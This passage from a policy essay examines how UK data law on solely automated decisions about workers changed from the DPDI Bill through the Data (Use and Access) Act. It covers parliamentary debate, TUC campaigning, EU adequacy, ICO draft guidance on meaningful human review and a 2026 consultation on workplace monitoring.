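Whittingdale said people would receive information as soon as practicable after a decision, including what they needed to contest it and ask for human review. Peacock replied with the case of 11 Just Eat couriers. According to a report by the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, they lost their work after automated accusations that they had claimed waiting payments they had not earned. The payments averaged £1.44. GPS records showed that the couriers had stayed near the restaurants, usually in the car park.

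That case suggests a person could have caught the errors by checking the records. A review after dismissal might catch them too, but the couriers would earn nothing from the app while they waited. The clause set no deadline for the review.

Lord Kamall, a Conservative peer, shared Labour's worry. In December 2024 he told the Lords that an airline's system had refused to let him board a flight. Staff couldn't explain why, and after two hours he had to go back to the check-in desk. He wanted immediate human intervention in such cases, because a review the next day would be little use to a passenger, or to a patient turned away from an operation.

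People also need to know that they can object. Officials conceded in the DPDI impact assessment that consumers might be unaware of their rights over automated decisions. Peacock proposed that the notice of a decision also set out those rights, with no extra administrative effort. Whittingdale thought the Bill already required this.

The industry's view of access requests made the problem worse for workers. techUK thought organisations should be able to refuse or charge for some requests, including repeated ones and those used "as a pre-litigation mechanism". It described such requests as not made in good faith, but a worker preparing to challenge a dismissal may honestly need to make one. The committee heard no figures on how often people contest automated decisions, how long reviews take or how many succeed, so the claim that review afterwards protects people just as well remained untested.

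### Who defines meaningful human involvement

Peacock wanted the ICO to write a statutory code with examples of real human involvement and of rubber-stamping. Whittingdale preferred non-statutory ICO guidance, which would be easier to update. He argued that what counts as meaningful involvement depends heavily on context, and that a fixed definition might exclude decisions that should be covered.

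This was a reasonable argument against a rigid definition, but it was hard to reconcile with the government's promise of legal certainty and its wish to let ministers define particular cases. Whittingdale pointed out that ministers would have to consult the Information Commissioner and get Parliament's approval. Peacock thought parliamentary approval was weak scrutiny for such a fundamental change. techUK welcomed the Bill's regulation-making powers as a way to keep up with innovation. The Home Office expected ministers to use the equivalent law enforcement power only rarely.

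Much of this dispute was about whether to trust future ministers, which evidence could hardly settle. But the Uber ruling showed how much the definition could matter. Baroness Kidron later supported an amendment, which she called "uncontroversial", to stop organisations from avoiding the rules on automated decisions by adding a trivial human step.

### Data law or employment law

Peacock proposed ten principles for digital information at work, prepared with the Institute for the Future of Work, a research organisation. Ministers would have had to consider them when making regulations on automated decision-making. The principles included consulting workers before and during the use of a system that could significantly affect them, and giving written explanations of decisions. Whittingdale answered that technology at work also raised questions of human rights, health and safety, and employment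 law, which went beyond a data protection bill. When Peacock described workers dismissed by algorithm, Whittingdale suggested that the employment tribunal would "presumably" need to develop its own way of handling such cases, but a tribunal can only apply the rights Parliament has created.

Chi Onwurah, another Labour MP, asked about the wider legislation, "if not now, when?" According to Parallel Parliament, Whittingdale acknowledged that online safety legislation had taken "far too long" and pointed her to the consultation on the government's AI white paper.

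The two sides were closer here than they sounded, and their dispute was over timing. Pakes had said he would have preferred an employment bill, and Labour's "New Deal for Working People" promised to make new surveillance technology subject to consultation and agreement with unions or elected staff representatives. But ministers were willing to relax data law before deciding what employment law should require, which would leave workers with less protection in the meantime. Labour in government also dealt with data and employment law separately. It relaxed Article 22 through the DUA Act and consulted on workplace monitoring technologies, and the TUC responded to the consultation in *Make Work Pay*.

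## The Data (Use and Access) Bill and what workers have now

The TUC seems to have said little in public about Labour's Bill. Its clearest statement came in May 2025, a month before Royal Assent, in its response to a government call for evidence on data intermediaries (organisations that manage data on other people's behalf). That response, *Data intermediaries* (2025), describes the Bill as a "missed opportunity to establish new digital rights".

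The TUC complained that the Bill left out the union right to members' data that it had proposed in its 2024 model Bill. Under that proposal, an employer would have two months to hand over the data, normally in anonymised form, and a union could go to an employment tribunal if the employer refused. The TUC gave the example of Amazon warehouses, where it said software sets targets that workers cannot see and managers can dismiss people for missing them.

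The TUC also warned that platform workers who act as substitutes on someone else's account can lose the right to make a subject access request. This is legally doubtful, because anyone whose data an organisation holds has that right, whatever their employment status. But substitutes can still have trouble using it, because the platform may hold their data under the account holder's name.

The response did not discuss the clause replacing Article 22. The TUC had opposed the same change in 2021 and 2023 and did not withdraw that opposition, but there is little evidence of how hard it fought the clause the second time.

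### Two letters without the TUC

Other groups led the public campaign against the clause. On 6 December 2024 the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group (2024) published a joint letter asking Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, to re-examine the clause. Its press release, *Letter to Peter Kyle*, counts trade unions among the signatories, but none of the 19 organisations listed is a union, and the TUC did not sign. Two trade unionists signed as individuals: John Chadfield, the Communication Workers Union's national officer for technology, and Wes Auden, from the health sector.

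The Bill kept a right to contest significant automated decisions, so the letter's signatories overstated their case. They wrote that students could challenge an algorithm's A-level grades under the existing law, but that such decisions "would not be open to challenge" under the Bill.

A second letter, to the Commons committee on the Bill, discussed the safeguards more carefully. No union signed this one either, but Worker Info Exchange, which had campaigned for the Uber drivers, did. *Data Use and Access Bill* (Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues, 2025) argued that the Bill changed when an organisation had to assess its system, a point the earlier debates had mostly missed. The old law required the organisation to work out in advance whether a system would make solely automated decisions, and which exception it could use. The Bill would let it switch the system on first and find out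 later, from the people affected, whether its safeguards worked.

They also pointed out that much personal data falls outside the special categories. An employer's software could score applicants on their postcode, regional accent or emotions inferred from their faces, and only the basic safeguards would apply. Equality law would still cover some of this, such as postcode scoring that disadvantaged an ethnic group, but an accent from a poor part of England is not a protected characteristic.

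### Two amendments about work and human review

Peers tried to change the Bill in Grand Committee, where the Lords examine legislation in detail but do not hold votes. Lord Clement-Jones tabled amendment 123C on 13 December 2024. As set out by Clement-Jones (2024), in *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, it would have given the Secretary of State 12 months to report on how automated decision-making and AI affected work. The report would have had to recommend how decision-makers should take account of three aims:

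- telling workers and their representatives when an employer uses such systems, how and why;
- giving them some control over data collected at work, even where it is not personal data; and
- letting them use data and automated systems to contact each other and organise.

The last two were close to what Towers had asked MPs for in 2023. But the amendment would have produced only a report with recommendations, not new rights, and it did not make it into the Act.

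Amendment 114, recorded by Parallel Parliament, was aimed at trivial human steps in automated decisions, and Baroness Kidron had called it uncontroversial. The Act has no separate rule against such steps. It relies on the word "meaningful", which should already exclude a token step, so the amendment would mainly have made that exclusion harder to dispute.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, proposed two related changes, which he described in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. The first would have given people a personalised explanation of an automated decision, including which of their data probably influenced it, or what change in the data would have produced a better result. The second would have required human reviewers to have the training and authority to correct the system.

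The minister replied to the amendments on automated decisions by saying that the ICO already had guidance on human review and would update it after the Bill passed. She added that the new provisions were meant to ensure that "people's futures are not being decided by an automated machine". But the clause lets organisations take most such decisions without a human, provided that the person affected can ask for human review afterwards.

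### What Labour dropped

The TUC did better on the rest of the old Bill. Its 2023 briefing had asked MPs to oppose seven groups of changes. Labour left three of them out of the new Bill, including the two that took up most of Towers's evidence.

| Change the TUC opposed in 2023 | What happened under the DUA Act |
|---|---|
| Shorter impact assessments, with no duty to seek workers' views | Dropped |
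| Refusal of "vexatious or excessive" access requests | Dropped; the test is still "manifestly unfounded or excessive" |
| Records of data processing only for high-risk uses | Dropped |
| General permission for solely automated decisions | Became law |
| Recognised legitimate interests, with no balancing test | Became law, but not as a basis for significant solely automated decisions |
| Looser rules on sending data abroad | Became law in similar form |
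| A new structure for the ICO, with ministers involved in appointments | Became law |

An employer planning intrusive monitoring must therefore still carry out a full DPIA and, "where appropriate", seek the views of workers or their representatives. That wording leaves employers as much discretion as it did in 2023. Workers can also make repeated access requests without having to show they are not being vexatious, but an organisation need only make a reasonable and proportionate search for the data.

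It is hard to know how much credit the TUC deserves for this. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, Labour's Act went less far than some earlier proposals partly because the European Commission would not approve a new data adequacy decision until it understood the changes.

### The warnings about the EU

In 2023 the TUC warned that weakening data protection law could lose Britain its EU adequacy decision. It said the EU could then demand extra checks on data transfers, and the cost to businesses would put jobs and working conditions at risk.

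This did not happen. The decision dated from 2021 and was due to expire on 27 June 2025, eight days after Royal Assent. The European Commission extended it by six months so it could assess the new law, then renewed it on 19 December 2025. According to eucrim's *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, the renewal followed an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, and approval by the member states.

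The Commission found that UK law still gave essentially equivalent protection, but the law school at UEA notes that the Board wanted close monitoring of several changes, including the new rules on automated decisions, the Secretary of State's powers and the governance of the ICO. The TUC had raised all three. The renewal lasts until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years, according to EUbusiness' *EU renews free personal data flow with UK*. If ministers used their powers to remove whole classes of decision from the safeguards, the reviewers could examine that.

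The TUC's second warning was about the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the post-Brexit treaty between the UK and the EU. Each side promised in Article 387 not to reduce workers' rights below their level at the end of 2020 in a way that affects trade or investment. The TUC had a legal opinion from Professor Federico Ortino, who thought diluting the GDPR might breach this promise. The TUC said that if the EU agreed with him, it could impose fines or suspend British access to its markets.

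The EU does not seem to have complained publicly about the DUA Act under Article 387. That argument was always harder to make than the one about adequacy, because the EU would have to show that a data protection rule counts as a labour protection and that relaxing it affected trade. Labour also kept the duty to seek workers' views in a DPIA, which is probably the part of data protection law most like an employment right.

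### How the ICO reads "meaningful"

The new ADM rules have applied since February 2026, and much of their effect on workers depends on the ICO. On 30 September 2026, the ICO's functions passed from a single commissioner to an Information Commission run by a board. The regulator's role and powers stayed the same, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The minister quoted in the announcement was Stephanie Peacock, who had led Labour's opposition to the ADM clause in 2023.

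The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules on 31 March 2026. Its chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets a fairly demanding test for human involvement. Besides the timing and authority that the ICO already asked for, a reviewer should consider the relevant data and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. Reviewers should check every decision, because spot checks leave some people with no human involvement at all. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

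Neither designing the software nor reviewing a decision only after the person complains counts as involvement. On this reading, the manager who closed the invented courier's account by clicking through a queue would fail on almost every point. The draft also includes much of what Lord Holmes wanted in the Act on training and authority, though guidance is easier to change than a statute and does not bind a court.

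One passage in the draft could help employers. The ICO says there that a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information, and not if it just applies a simple rule that a human has already set, such as a shop's rule about which payment cards to accept. Suppose a delivery company closes the account of any courier who misses three shifts in a month, and software counts the shifts. The draft leaves room for the company to argue that a human made the decision when writing the rule, so the safeguards do not apply. A courier who missed a shift because the app crashed would need those safeguards as much as one with a bad fraud score. The ICO would have good reason to reject the argument, since elsewhere in the chapter it does not count designing a system as human involvement.

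The chapter repeats the ICO's earlier workplace examples of recruitment, shift pay and a lateness warning, but gives none about dismissal. Dismissal plainly meets the threshold, because it ends a contract and usually an income, though an example would have helped with the harder question of how closely a manager must examine the software's evidence against a worker.

The guidance has also been slow to become final. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's AI and ADM guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and ADM. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO was also collecting evidence for the code on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's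 behalf, until 20 November. The minister promised peers updated guidance in 2024, but employers have so far had nine months of the new law with only a draft.

### Employers who did not think they were automating

The ICO's work on recruitment gives the best evidence so far of how employers apply the test. During 2025 it contacted 37 employers that it thought were likely to be using automated recruitment tools. It met 16 by video, corresponded with the other 21, and looked at privacy notices, DPIAs and software demonstrations. Most employers said they were probably not making solely automated decisions. The *Introduction* to the ICO's findings reports that the ICO disagreed in 16 cases, and that all 16 employers agreed to act on its recommendations.

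These figures do not show how common the practice is, because the ICO picked employers that already looked likely to use the tools. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* describes the work as voluntary, not an audit or investigation. The ICO found that employers needed to tell candidates more about automated decisions, and that employers who involved humans needed to do so for every candidate at a given stage. If recruiters read the applications near the pass mark and let software reject the rest, the candidates rejected by the software have had a solely automated decision.

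The ICO gathered these findings mostly while the Article 22 prohibition was still in force. The prohibition had not stopped these employers from automating decisions, apparently because they did not realise that it applied to them. That weakens both the claim that Article 22 was holding back useful technology and the claim that it was protecting job applicants. The new safeguards have the same problem, because an employer that believes its recruiters are making the decisions will not tell rejected applicants that software rejected them, or that they can ask for a human to review the decision.

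In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe sensibly advises employers to treat any automated scoring, filtering or ranking of candidates as ADM until they can establish otherwise.

The ICO has said it will take further action if necessary, but its recruitment work has so far produced recommendations and no fines. The new articles do not seem to have led to a reported penalty or court ruling yet, which is unsurprising because they cover only decisions made since February. A worker who complains may also have to wait. In June 2026 critics accused the regulator of ignoring thousands of data protection complaints and threatened legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026).

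### Back to employment law

In July 2026 the Department for Business and Trade opened a consultation on workplace monitoring technologies. The consultation follows up Labour's promise of negotiation aimed at agreement with unions or elected staff representatives. It also covers systems that make decisions about workers. The department lists promotion, discipline, dismissal, redundancy and shift allocation among the decisions that employers might automate entirely.

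The department offered three options and said it had no settled preference:

- **A statutory code of practice.** Employment tribunals would take the code into account, and could adjust compensation by up to 25% if an employer had unreasonably failed to follow it.
- **A legal duty to consult and negotiate.** Employers would have to discuss new monitoring technology with unions or elected representatives and try to reach agreement, but could go ahead without it. Tribunals would enforce the procedure.
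- **Non-statutory guidance.** Employers could choose whether to follow it.

Only the duty to consult and negotiate would fulfil the promise. The department nevertheless wrote that "no intervention remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence did not show a clear problem. It was concerned that a duty would burden small firms, and that it would be hard to say when consultation should start because employers often introduce software through pilots and updates.

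The code would be much weaker. A worker could not bring a claim just because an employer had ignored it, and would first have to win on some other ground, such as unfair dismissal. An employee awarded £10,000 could then receive up to £2,500 more. The invented courier probably could not claim unfair dismissal, because only employees can, and delivery companies rarely accept that their couriers are employees. She could still use the code if she had a discrimination claim. The department acknowledged this gap.

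None of the options would bring back the prohibition on solely automated decisions. But a duty to negotiate could matter more to many workers than the prohibition, because a union could argue about the fraud score, the threshold and the appeal process before the company used them.

Adam Cantwell-Corn, the TUC's policy lead on technology and AI, and his colleague Isabella Rhodes wrote the TUC's response, published on 28 September. They welcomed the consultation and, near the start of the response, quoted the promise of negotiation. They argued that employers were introducing monitoring without the consultation needed for fair and effective adoption, and so were losing workers' trust and expertise. This fits the direction of the TUC's recent work on AI. In a submission that July, the TUC (2026) argued that businesses' use of AI was widespread but "remains shallow", and its 2025 strategy, *Building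 a pro-worker AI innovation strategy*, was also about how employers and government should adopt the technology.

The TUC cited a 2020 survey of 7,500 Prospect members to show that workers lack a say. More than 70% had "no confidence" in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. The survey covered only one union and predates most employers' access to current AI tools. The government's own figures are not much firmer, as the consultation quotes estimates of workplace monitoring that range from 20% to 85%.
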